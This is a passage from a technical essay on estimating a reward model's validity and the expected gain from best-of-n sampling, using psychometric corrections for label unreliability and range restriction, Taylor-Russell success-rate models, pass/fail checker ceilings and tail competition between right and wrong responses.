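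### Noise in the quality labels

Human labels contain errors too, and random errors make a reward model look worse than it is. Psychologists call the share of the variance in a set of ratings that reflects real differences, rather than the raters' errors, its reliability (R). If the errors are random, the observed correlation is the true validity multiplied by √R, so dividing by √R recovers the validity:

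ρ = r_observed / √R

This is the classical correction for attenuation. It also implies that no scorer's expected correlation with the ratings can exceed √R. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses this ceiling to judge models against noisy human ratings. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of marking spoken English, a single rater has a reliability of 0.371, so even a perfect scorer would correlate only 0.61 with that rater's marks.

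SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?* lists the correction for unreliability in the performance measure as one of the two most common in hiring research, along with the correction for range restriction. The performance measure is usually a supervisor's rating, and *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* found that these ratings have an average reliability of 0.52 between raters. A test that correlates 0.25 with one supervisor's ratings therefore has an estimated validity of 0.25/√0.52 = 0.35.

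For best-of-n sampling, reliability must also be measured within prompts. Suppose one person rates every response, and the ratings have a variance of 100, with 60 from differences between prompts, 20 from real differences between responses to the same prompt, and 20 from the rater's errors. The pooled reliability is 80/100 = 0.80. Within prompts, only 20 of the remaining 40 reflects real differences, so the reliability is 0.50. If the observed within-prompt correlation is 0.27, correcting it with the within-prompt reliability gives a validity of 0.27/√0.50 = 0.38, whereas the pooled reliability would give 0.30.

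Two people rating the same responses are enough to estimate the within-prompt reliability. Subtracting each rater's average for the prompt and correlating what remains gives the reliability of one rater, R₁. The average of k raters has a reliability of kR₁/(1 + (k − 1)R₁). In the example, a second rater would raise the reliability from 0.50 to 0.67 and the expected observed correlation from 0.27 to 0.31.

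A user who only wants to predict the gain in points can skip the correction. Errors in the labels lower the observed correlation, but they raise the observed spread of quality by the same factor, so the product ρσ is unchanged. In the example, the observed standard deviation within a prompt is √40 = 6.3 points and the true one is √20 = 4.5 points. Both 0.27 × 6.3 and 0.38 × 4.5 give 1.7, so the predicted gain at n = 8 is 2.4 points. Correcting the validity but not the spread would give 3.4 points, which is 41% too high.

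Validity needs no correction for the reward model's random errors. An LLM judge may grade the same response differently each time, but best-of-n sampling will use those grades, so the validity should reflect that variation.

### When the correction is not legitimate

Dividing by √R assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated to the reward model's. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) states the equivalent condition for right-or-wrong labels, which is that once the truth is known, the human's label must give no further information about the judge's. Shared biases violate this assumption. If the raters and the reward model both overrate long answers, for example, their shared error raises the measured validity, and dividing by √R raises it further.

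Suppose a reward model's score correlates 0.30 with true quality and 0.20 with the labelling errors, and the labels have a reliability of 0.50. The observed correlation is (0.30 + 0.20)/√2 = 0.35. Correcting for the labels' unreliability raises it to 0.50, which is further from the true 0.30. Labels written by another language model carry this risk. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to label the responses in its benchmark, and GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 75% to 78% of pairs. The judge with the best overall score on that benchmark was GPT-4o, a later model from the same company. GPT-4o may have been the best judge, but the benchmark's design makes it impossible to separate skill from shared errors.

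Raters can also agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. One judge, Qwen2.5-32B, gave scores that correlated 0.55 on average with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Both panels were reliable, at about 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. For ratings of coherence, correcting for unreliability raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowdworkers at 0.03.

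A better judge would not have closed the gap. As the judge grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed at or below 0.05. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article, but Narayanan found no sign that they varied with the system that wrote the summary. Even consistent labels are of little use for measuring validity within a prompt if they mostly distinguish between prompts.

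The experts' agreement may also overstate their reliability. They rated the summaries twice, and could see each other's first scores during the second round. Between the rounds, a standard measure of their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that rise may come from experts copying each other's errors, which would make the correction too small. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues more broadly that researchers validate LLM judges against human judgments collected so inconsistently that those judgments may not be valid.

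### What benchmarks reveal about validity

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to connect pairwise accuracy, which most reward-model benchmarks report, to practical results. They used each of nine reward models to train a copy of the same language model, and collected 12,190 human votes on the trained copies. Accuracy on individual pairs of responses was the best predictor of which copies people preferred. A reward model's ability to rank 20 language models by overall quality barely predicted those preferences.

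The second measure is uninformative because it averages over prompts. As a judge, GPT-4o ranked the 20 language models almost exactly as human voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but it agreed with the voters on only 68% of individual comparisons. Its errors on single prompts cancelled out in the ranking. They remain in best-of-n sampling because it makes a separate choice on every prompt.

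Frick and colleagues also built a test much closer to best-of-n sampling. They collected 32 responses to each prompt from one language model and automatically checked which were correct. The most accurate reward model scored the correct response higher in 69% of pairs on average. Its accuracy was 79% on competition mathematics but 59% on difficult science questions, so one validity figure cannot cover every use of a reward model.

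Two judges that are equally accurate on pairs of responses can differ in accuracy on longer lists. Zhou and colleagues tested both, counting a list as correct only if the best response outscored all the others. On questions about helpfulness, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the reward model InternLM2-20B were each right on 76.3% of pairs, but Gemini was right on 53.6% of lists and InternLM2-20B on 58.5%. Accuracy on lists also tracked the reward models' performance in best-of-n sampling more closely than accuracy on pairs did.

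In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for the features that make a benchmark informative. They took 14 reward models for mathematics and measured how far each fell short of a perfect selector or a stronger reward model as n rose to 1,024. Then they scored the same models on 16 versions of a benchmark and checked which versions predicted the shortfall.

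The choice of responses made a large difference. One version followed an older benchmark, RewardBench, and paired correct solutions written by people with incorrect ones from GPT-4. It explained 3% of the variation in the shortfall for one of the two language models tested. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for machine-written ones, so a reward model could often tell the two apart without checking the mathematics. The best version, which explained 94%, used three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of language models and gave credit only when every correct solution outscored every incorrect one.

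Kim and colleagues call the shortfall the degree of overoptimization, but the name is misleading because a reward model with low validity falls far short of a perfect selector even if its choices keep improving with n. Their results are better evidence about validity than about the point at which more selection hurts. Kim and colleagues also warn against choosing a benchmark only because it predicts this shortfall, since the benchmark versions that predicted it best were not the best at predicting the results of training with the reward model.

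Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and in most areas the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They scored 113 reward models on it and used each to choose the best of 16 responses in seven separate tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Across the reward models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average best-of-16 result.

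The 0.87 correlation compares averages across reward models, so it is not the validity of any one of them. It means that the benchmark is a good guide to which of two reward models will select better. The 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent, and this wide range raises the correlation for the same reason that unhelpful responses raised Landesberg's. The benchmark will probably be a weaker guide for a developer choosing among the ten best.

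The link was also weaker for some tasks, including tests of obscure facts and precise instruction following. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average of any reward model, 84.1%, but scored 66.3% on the benchmark's own instruction-following questions. It scored 77.6% on mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% despite a lower average. For a single application, the score on that kind of task is more useful than the overall rank.

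How well benchmark scores predict best-of-n results varies across specialised uses. In counselling dialogue, *PRMB* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.63 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-n results, and 0.70 for a benchmark built for that purpose. It measured quality by similarity to a reference counsellor's reply, a crude measure. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) covered tasks where the better response depends on the individual user, and found a rank correlation with best-of-n results of 0.26 for its own benchmark and 0.09 for two others.

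As Gui and colleagues point out, all these benchmarks average over the whole range of scores, so they could miss a failure confined to the top 1%, which supplies about half the winners at n = 64.

Recent figures often still have the defect of pooling across prompts. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that a reward model's scores for robots' behaviour have a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.42 when the model rates one attempt at a time and 0.55 when it compares two. The sample was 1,000 random test cases, so the 0.42 mixes differences between tasks with differences between attempts at the same task. Without knowing how much of the variance is between tasks and how much is within them, we can't use it to calculate the model's validity for choosing among several attempts at one task.

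## Adjusting validity for a narrower or wider pool

A validity figure applies to the pool of candidates it was measured on. If a service chooses among responses that are more alike than those in the benchmark, the reward model's validity will usually be lower in use than on the benchmark. Industrial psychologists face this problem in almost every study, because a firm can observe job performance only among the applicants it hires.

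Suppose a test has a validity of 0.50 among all applicants. If the firm hires the top-scoring half, the correlation between score and performance among its hires is only 0.33. If it hires the top tenth, the correlation is 0.23. The test is as good as before, but the people hired have similar scores, so other influences explain more of the differences in their performance. Psychologists call this range restriction. In Project A, a large US Army study from the 1980s, correcting for it raised the correlation between general mental ability and soldiers' proficiency from 0.47 to 0.65, according to *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023).

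### Thorndike's Case II

Robert Thorndike's 1949 textbook *Personnel Selection* gave formulas for several kinds of restriction, which psychologists still know by their case numbers. Case II applies when the pools differ because of selection on the score itself:

ρ_new = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

Here ρ is the validity in the pool where the developer measured it, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the new pool divided by that in the original pool. For best-of-n sampling, both standard deviations must be calculated among responses to the same prompt.

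The formula assumes that average quality rises with the score along the same straight line in both pools, and that quality varies equally around that line at every score. In the measured pool, the score explains a share ρ² of the variance in quality and leaves 1 − ρ² unexplained. If the standard deviation of the scores is multiplied by u, the explained variance is multiplied by u² and the unexplained variance stays the same. The new validity is the square root of the explained share of the new total variance.

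If a reward model has a validity of 0.60 on a benchmark and the scores of deployed candidates have half the standard deviation, the explained variance falls from 0.36 to 0.09, while the unexplained variance stays at 0.64. The new validity is √(0.09/0.73) = 0.35. With u = 2, the same formula converts 0.35 back to 0.60.

Quality also varies less in the narrower pool, so σ falls to √0.73, or about 85%, of its benchmark value. The product ρσ, which determines the gain at a given n, falls by exactly half. Under Case II the gain always scales by u, so a developer who wants only the gain in points can skip the formula and multiply the benchmark gain by u.

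Noisy labels require a second correction, and the order of the two corrections changes the result. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, advise correcting for unreliability first and range restriction second when the correlation and the reliability estimate come from the same sample. Suppose the observed correlation on the benchmark is 0.42 and the labels there have a reliability of 0.50. Correcting for reliability gives 0.59, and Case II then gives 0.35. The reverse order gives 0.32, because it applies the benchmark's reliability to a narrower pool, where the same labelling errors would make the labels less reliable.

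### Direct and indirect restriction

Range restriction is direct when candidates were selected only on the score under study. It is indirect when they were selected on another variable, z, and the spread of scores narrowed only because z correlates with them. Sackett and colleagues call direct restriction exceedingly rare in hiring, since firms almost never hire on one test score alone.

Indirect restriction can be much weaker than direct restriction. If a firm hires the top tenth of applicants on z, and z correlates 0.5 with a test, the standard deviation of test scores falls by only 11%. Selecting on the test itself would reduce it by 59%. If the test is one part of what the firm selects on, the reduction lies in between. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, calculate that when two tests correlate 0.25 with each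 other, each correlates 0.79 with their average. Hiring the top tenth on that average reduces the standard deviation of each test by 31%.

Thorndike's Case III handles indirect restriction when the relevant correlations are known. With r_zS for the correlation of z with the score, r_zV for its correlation with quality, and u_z for the change in the spread of z:

ρ_new = [ρ + r_zS r_zV (u_z² − 1)] / √{[1 + r_zS² (u_z² − 1)] × [1 + r_zV² (u_z² − 1)]}

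If z is the score, this reduces to Case II. If z is true quality, the expression is the same, but the change in the spread of quality replaces u. Confusing the two cases can cause a large error. The table covers different ways of narrowing a pool that starts with a benchmark validity of 0.60 and a standard deviation of quality of 10 points.

| Change in the pool | Spread of scores | Spread of quality | Validity | Gain at n = 8 |
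|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 points | 0.60 | 8.5 points |
| Selection on the score halves its spread | 50% | 8.5 points | 0.35 | 4.3 points |
| Quality differences and the reward model's errors both halve | 50% | 5 points | 0.60 | 4.3 points |
| Quality differences halve, errors stay the same | 85% | 5 points | 0.35 | 2.5 points |

In the last row the spread of scores falls by only 15%, because most of it came from the reward model's errors. A developer who applied Case II to that fall would predict a validity of 0.54 and a gain of 7.3 points, almost three times the true gain.

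### Benchmarks that mix weak and strong models

Benchmark builders often collect responses from many language models, while a service usually samples from one. Large differences in quality are easier to detect. In Landesberg's side-by-side comparisons, GPT-5 was right on 66.3% of pairs with a small quality gap and 94.1% of pairs with a large one. Including deliberately unhelpful responses in that study raised every measure of the judge's skill, an extreme case of the same effect.

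Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of responses from a weak and a strong model. Each model's responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 10 points, the strong model's average is 20 points higher, and the reward model's validity is 0.35 on either model's responses alone. If the reward model scores both models' responses by the same rule, with the same errors, its validity on the mixed pool is 0.47.

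The distortion is larger if the reward model also gives higher scores to the strong model's style. If the two models' average scores are three standard deviations apart, the validity over the mixed pool is 0.73, and the standard deviation of scores is 1.8 times that within one model. Case II adjusts 0.73 down to 0.50, which is above the true 0.35. The formula fails because one straight line can't describe both the difference between the models and the differences among one model's responses.

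If the benchmark has several responses per prompt from each model, the developer can avoid the formula by calculating the correlation within each prompt and model. Frick and colleagues' test already has this form, with 32 responses per prompt from a single model, but its results may not carry over to a different language model.

### Low sampling temperature

The temperature setting controls how often a language model picks a less likely next word. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely one, so its responses to a prompt resemble one another. Training a model on its own highest-scoring responses can narrow the pool in a similar way.

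A lower temperature doesn't select responses by their scores, so Case II isn't the natural description. The effect of lowering the temperature on validity depends on the source of the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates long answers and the answers now have similar lengths, the errors shrink along with the differences in quality. Validity may then stay at 0.60, as in the third row of the table, although the gain still halves. If an LLM judge gives the same response a different grade each time, its errors don't shrink, and the last row is a better description. Most reward models probably fall between those two rows.

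Temperature can also change the average quality of responses, so a smaller gain from selection may start from a better average. It therefore makes sense to compare the average quality of the winners at each temperature.

### Feedback only on winners

A service that shows users only the winning response gets feedback only on winners. If a single reward model's score picked the winner, the range restriction is direct, which rarely happens in hiring. When scores are measured relative to each prompt's average, their standard deviation among best-of-8 winners is 61% of that among all responses, and among best-of-100 winners it is 43%. A reward model with a validity of 0.40 would therefore show a correlation of about 0.26 among winners at n = 8 and 0.18 at n = 100, even if every prompt had the same average quality. A developer who compared the two correlations could wrongly conclude that the larger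 n had made the reward model worse.

Winner-only logs meet Case II's requirement that the restriction be direct, but they rarely meet its other requirements. They contain one judged response per prompt, so they mix differences between prompts with differences between responses. The developer can subtract each prompt's average score, because the losers have scores too, but can't subtract its average quality. If prompts differ in average quality as much as responses to one prompt do, the correlation at n = 8 falls from 0.26 to 0.18. Case II raises it to only 0.28, still below the true validity of 0.40.

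The logs also contain almost no data on ordinary responses. At n = 8, only one winner in 256 has a score below the median for its prompt. If a reward model reliably detected bad responses but couldn't rank good ones, its scores would have no correlation with quality among winners, and the Case II correction would leave that correlation at zero. Yet its winners might be much better than random responses, because it keeps the bad ones from winning.

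Even when the relationship is linear, its slope is hard to estimate from a narrow range of scores. Reaching the same precision as with random responses takes about 2.7 times as many labels with winners at n = 8, and about 5.4 times as many with winners at n = 100.

### Labelling some of the losers

Labelling a random sample of losing responses avoids these problems. For each of a few hundred random prompts, the developer picks one loser at random and has graders judge it alongside the winner, without telling them which is which. If D is the average difference in quality between winner and loser, the gain over a random response is

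gain = (1 − 1/n) × D

The average difference is multiplied by 1 − 1/n because a random response would itself be the winner one time in n. At n = 8, an average difference of 5 points means a gain of 4.4 points. This calculation doesn't assume a linear relationship or a normal distribution, and it doesn't require an estimate of u. Differences between prompts cancel because both responses answer the same prompt. If quality has a standard deviation of 10 points within prompts, 200 pairs are enough to estimate the gain with a standard error of about one point.

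The developer must compare the winner with a randomly chosen loser. Runners-up have scores close to the winner's, so using them would usually understate the gain. To estimate the validity as well as the gain, the developer should label two or more responses drawn at random from the whole batch, which includes the winner.

Users can't rate responses they never saw, so this method requires paid graders or a small experiment. For example, the service could show a randomly chosen response on 1% of requests and compare the feedback with that on the responses the reward model normally picks. Those requests would lose the benefit of selection, but the feedback would come from real users.

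### The dispute over hiring corrections

Employers can't easily measure how well rejected applicants would do the job, since that would mean hiring people who failed the test. They depend on the adjustment formulas instead, and psychologists disagree about how often these have been misused.

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of test validities, all corrected for range restriction and for unreliable performance ratings. It became the standard reference. In 2022 Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens argued that the corrections behind such figures had been too large for decades. Sackett and colleagues set the two sets of estimates side by side:

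| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Sackett and colleagues accept Thorndike's formulas but object to the value of u that analysts used in them. Most studies don't report how much applicants' scores varied, so analysts took an average u from the studies that did and applied it to all of them. The studies that reported it had tested applicants, and restriction in such studies can be severe. But about 80% of all studies tested current employees, usually hired by other means. Restriction in those studies is indirect, and Sackett and colleagues calculate that it matters only when the old selection method correlates above about 0.70 with the new test and the firm hired a tenth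 of applicants or fewer. Some of the revisions also reflect newer data. For cognitive ability, a later analysis of 113 studies from this century gave a still lower corrected validity of 0.23.

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputes the advice against correcting studies of current employees and describes conditions in which range restriction in such studies is substantial. Sackett and colleagues accept that such conditions exist but think them uncommon, and they favour correction whenever the spread is known. Other critics pointed to surveys in which studies of applicants and of employees found similar validities. Sackett and colleagues reply that one of those surveys, from 1984, supports them. In that survey, cognitive tests had an average observed validity of 0.34 among current employees, 0.30 among applicants when the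 firm ignored the scores, and 0.26 among applicants when it used the scores to hire.

The corrected validity depends heavily on u, and estimates of u for a single dataset have differed. Hunter estimated from US Employment Service studies that the standard deviation of employees' scores was 0.67 times that of applicants' scores. A 2019 reanalysis of reports underlying the same data put the ratio at 0.77, and Sackett and colleagues adjusted it further to 0.86. For an observed validity of 0.30, Case II gives corrected values of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.34 respectively.

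Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, defend large corrections. In their most striking example, correcting for unreliable ratings and indirect restriction raised the validity of cognitive tests for highly complex jobs from 0.23 to 0.88. They reply to sceptics that an old or low value of u isn't necessarily wrong, and that the corrected figure describes applicants, who vary far more than the people hired. That is a fair point about what the figure means, but a correction this large makes the result depend more on the assumed spread than on the observed correlation. Under Case II, with a rating reliability of 0.52, reaching 0.88 would require applicants' scores to vary about 5.5 times as much as employees'. Corrections for indirect restriction can reach 0.88 with a smaller ratio, because they treat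 part of the spread in scores as error that selection does not reduce.

Later evidence suggests that even a correct u goes out of date. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity*, examined 649 validity coefficients from four periods. Applicants for a given occupation had become more alike as education rose, so corrections that used the spread of the whole working population were too large. With recent occupational figures, the correction was minimal in about 75% of cases. A public benchmark can go out of date in the same way if its responses come from older models whose quality varied more.

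Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) argue for "considered" rather than "conservative" estimation, and Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) have replied in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*. The case against borrowing u from a different kind of study seems strong. It is less clear what to do when no good value of u is available, because leaving a validity uncorrected amounts to assuming that u is 1.

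### When the spread of candidates is poorly known

Sackett and colleagues would rather understate a validity than overstate it, so they make no correction when they lack a credible estimate of u. This is cautious in hiring because the uncorrected figure is usually too low. It is also cautious for a correlation from logs that record only the winners, if range restriction is the main distortion. When a benchmark's pool is wider than the service's will be, the uncorrected figure is too high, so the cautious choice is to adjust it downward.

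Suppose the benchmark validity is 0.60, and the developer believes that the standard deviation of deployed scores is between 0.4 and 0.8 times that of benchmark scores, most likely 0.6 times. Under Case II, the validity is then between 0.29 and 0.51, with a best estimate of 0.41. Sackett and colleagues prefer underestimates, so they would favour planning with 0.29. Their critics would use 0.41, because a deliberately low estimate is still biased and could lead the developer to reject a useful reward model.

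A developer can narrow that range far more easily than an employer, who often has no record of the applicants they turned away. The developer can generate a few hundred responses at the intended settings, score them with the reward model and calculate the spread of scores within each prompt, all without human labels. But the developer can't tell from that spread whether the reward model's errors shrank along with the differences in quality, so choosing between the last two rows of the earlier table still requires quality labels on the deployed model's responses.

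## When a response is simply right or wrong

The gain formula treats quality as a matter of degree, but an answer to a mathematics problem is usually either right or wrong. If right answers count as 1 and wrong ones as 0, the formula can predict success rates above 100% at large n. For example, if half of a model's answers are right, quality has a standard deviation of 0.5. With a correlation of 0.4 between score and correctness, the formula predicts a gain of 0.2 × e_n, giving a success rate of 81% at n = 10, 100% at n = 100 and 115% at n = 1,000.

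### The Taylor-Russell model

Taylor and Russell's 1939 tables avoid this problem. Their model assumes that each applicant's performance is continuous and jointly normal with the test score, and that an applicant is satisfactory if their performance is above a threshold. For answers to mathematics problems, a continuous level of correctness is a modelling device, since nobody can observe how close a wrong answer came to being right.

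Let z₀ be the lowest standardized score that a firm accepts and v₀ the performance threshold. The selection ratio (SR) is the share of applicants above z₀, and the base rate b is the share above v₀. The success rate among those hired is

success rate = (1/SR) × ∫ ∫ φ₂(z, v; ρ) dv dz, over z > z₀ and v > v₀

where φ₂ is the bivariate normal density, exp(−(z² − 2ρzv + v²) / (2(1 − ρ²))) / (2π√(1 − ρ²)).

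*Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to hiring software, works through a case with a base rate of 0.5, a selection ratio of 0.2 and a validity of 0.35. Out of 1,000 applicants, a firm hires 200, of whom 139 (about 70%) succeed and 61 fail. Of the 800 rejected applicants, 361 would have succeeded.

The teaching chapter *Tests, Decisions and Outcomes* estimates the share of applicants who are both hired and satisfactory with the shortcut b × SR + r√(b(1 − b) × SR(1 − SR)). This is exact only if r is the correlation between being hired and being satisfactory, each recorded as yes or no. Using the validity of 0.35 for r gives a success rate of 85% instead of 70%.

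### From the tables to best-of-n

In the Taylor-Russell model, a response with standardized score z is right with probability

P(right | z) = Φ((ρz − v₀) / √(1 − ρ²))

The hiring tables average this probability over everyone above the cutoff. For best-of-n sampling, we average it over the distribution of the highest of n scores instead:

success rate = ∫ P(right | z) × n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the standard normal density. With a validity of 0.5 and a base rate of 0.5, best-of-10 succeeds 80% of the time. The hiring table for a selection ratio of 0.1 slightly overstates this, at 84%.

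The ρ in this model is the correlation with the unobserved continuous quality. The correlation with right-or-wrong labels is ρ multiplied by φ(v₀)/√(b(1 − b)), a factor of 0.80 at a base rate of 50% and 0.47 at 5%. A reward model with ρ = 0.5 would therefore show a correlation with the labels of 0.40 at a base rate of 50% and 0.24 at 5%. Dividing the measured correlation by this factor gives the ρ that the model needs. The measured correlation of 0.4 in the opening example corresponds to ρ = 0.5, and the model's predictions then stay below 100%, at 80% for n = 10, 92% for n = 100 and 97% for n = 1,000.

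The next table shows success rates for other base rates, all with ρ = 0.5.

| Base rate | Best of 4 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 4% | 11% |
| 5% | 11% | 17% | 33% |
| 20% | 36% | 47% | 68% |
| 50% | 71% | 80% | 92% |
| 80% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| 95% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Best-of-10 adds 30 percentage points at a base rate of 50%, but only 12 points at a base rate of 5% and 5 points at 95%. At a base rate of 5%, a right answer has to be 1.64 standard deviations above average, while the winner of ten averages only 0.77 above. At 95%, only five points are left to gain. Low validity makes the gain at low base rates even smaller. In the original table for a 5% base rate, reprinted by O'Reilly, a firm that hires the top 5% on a test with validity 0.15 raises its success rate only from 5% to 9%.

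However, percentage points can understate the value of selection when the base rate is high. Going from 95% to 99.6% removes more than nine tenths of the errors, which could matter more to a user than going from 50% to 80%.

Solving the model for n gives the number of responses needed to reach a given success rate. From a base rate of 50%, reaching 90% takes about 57 responses with a reward model that has ρ = 0.5, and about 2,200 with one that has ρ = 0.35.

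All these figures depend on the assumption of joint normality. In *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, Allred (1991) constructed two sets of 1,000 imaginary test-takers, both with a validity of 0.65. In the first set, everyone in the top four of ten score bands succeeded. In the second, low scorers reliably failed, but so did many high scorers. A cutoff in the middle of the scale gave the same share of correct decisions in both sets. Because only the highest scores matter in best-of-n sampling, the first test would be excellent for it and the second much less useful.

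### The ceiling of a pass/fail checker

Programmers often check generated code with unit tests, which run it on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Code either passes or fails, so the user can't become more selective by raising the cutoff.

Suppose a share p of responses is right, a share c of the right ones pass, and a share f of the wrong ones pass. Among all responses, pc are right and pass, while (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. The probability that a passing response is right is therefore

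P(right | pass) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Drawing more responses makes it more likely that at least one passes the check, but it doesn't make a passing response more likely to be right. If a share r of responses fail the check and sampling stops at the first one that passes, the chance of getting a right answer within n attempts is P(right | pass) × (1 − rⁿ), which cannot exceed P(right | pass).

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, estimated these quantities for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. On hard tasks, 13% of its programs were right. All of these passed the tests, but so did 25% of the wrong ones. The ceiling on those tasks is therefore 0.13/(0.13 + 0.87 × 0.25) = 37%, and accuracy with ten attempts is within a percentage point of it. On easy tasks, 87% of programs were right and the ceiling is 96%.

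Since 58% of the tasks were easy, the overall success rate is 56% with one attempt and at most 72% with any number of attempts. A stronger model that is right 75% of the time would do better with a single attempt. Tests that let through half as many wrong programs would raise that maximum to about 80%.

Stroebl and colleagues looked for such wrong programs by running the ordinary tests and then much more extensive ones. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, and several models, even with unlimited attempts, could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. Much of this effect came from tasks with poor tests. One program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, also cut off their decimals. It passed because the ordinary tests contained only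 whole numbers.

The share of passing programs that are wrong also grows on later attempts. Based on the estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, 16% of programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third. The share grows even though the tests are as good as before, because most of the easy tasks are already finished and hard ones remain.

In this example, if accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, it is best not to try at all. Stroebl and colleagues plotted HumanEval results for four models, and the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all of them when the harm was four times the benefit. When the harm was smaller, the best number was much higher for some models.

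This is different from overoptimization. The value falls because the user could have returned nothing, which is better than returning a wrong program. Ordinary best-of-n sampling always returns something. If every right program passes the tests, any program that fails is wrong, so replacing it with a wrong program that passes doesn't lower accuracy. More attempts may therefore stop raising accuracy once it reaches its ceiling, but they can't lower it.

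*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) later compared automatic and manual marking of solutions to mathematics problems, and also found false positives. Accuracy generally rose with n under both kinds of marking, but automatic marking overestimated the success rate at every n. False positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) studied responses that are unacceptable rather than strictly wrong. On hard prompts, ordinary best-of-n accepted more than twice as many unacceptable responses at n = 32 as at n = 1.

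If every response to a prompt is unacceptable and each has a 2% chance of scoring above the pass mark, there is a 48% chance that at least one of 32 responses will pass. Rho and Lee let annotators reject all the responses they saw, and trained a reward model in which a score of zero separates acceptable from unacceptable responses. Using this model with a strict pass mark and the option to return nothing cut false acceptances by 70%.

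### Competition between the highest scores

A reward model gives a wide range of scores, so a user can be more selective by raising n. Whether that helps depends on which responses get the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n sampling as a contest between right and wrong responses. If a fraction p of responses are right on average, then about np of the n responses are right and n(1 − p) are wrong. The selected response is right only if the best-scoring right response scores higher than every wrong one.

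Suppose each response is right with probability p, and the reward model's pairwise accuracy, the probability that it scores a right response above a wrong one, is a. Going from one response to two changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2a − 1), which is positive whenever a is above one half. At very large n, average scores matter little, and accuracy depends on whether right or wrong responses have more extreme high scores.

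Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for right responses, and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. Pairwise accuracy is above one half when μ_c > μ_w, but when n is large enough, the top-scoring response almost always comes from the group with the larger standard deviation. There are therefore four patterns, depending on which group has the larger mean and which has the larger standard deviation. The shares are the proportions of studied problems that met each condition on the means and standard deviations.

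| Pattern as n grows | Means | Standard deviations | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises towards 100% | μ_c > μ_w | σ_c > σ_w | 18.1% |
| Accuracy rises, then falls towards 0 | μ_c > μ_w | σ_w > σ_c | 70.8% |
| Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | μ_c < μ_w | σ_c > σ_w | 1.4% |
| Accuracy falls towards 0 | μ_c < μ_w | σ_w > σ_c | 9.7% |

If the standard deviations are equal, the selected response will almost always come from the group with the higher mean when n is large. If the means are equal too, selection is no better than chance.

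Even when the error rate falls steadily as n grows, it can fall slowly. With a perfect checker, the chance of failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with n. With normally distributed scores and σ_c 20% larger than σ_w, the main factor in the error rate is n^(−0.44). By that factor alone, halving the error takes about five times as many responses, though other terms change the rate somewhat.

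### The turning point

In the pattern where accuracy rises and then falls, right responses have the higher average but wrong ones have the wider spread. The highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Setting this equal for the two groups gives

μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n)

and solving for n gives the turning point:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))
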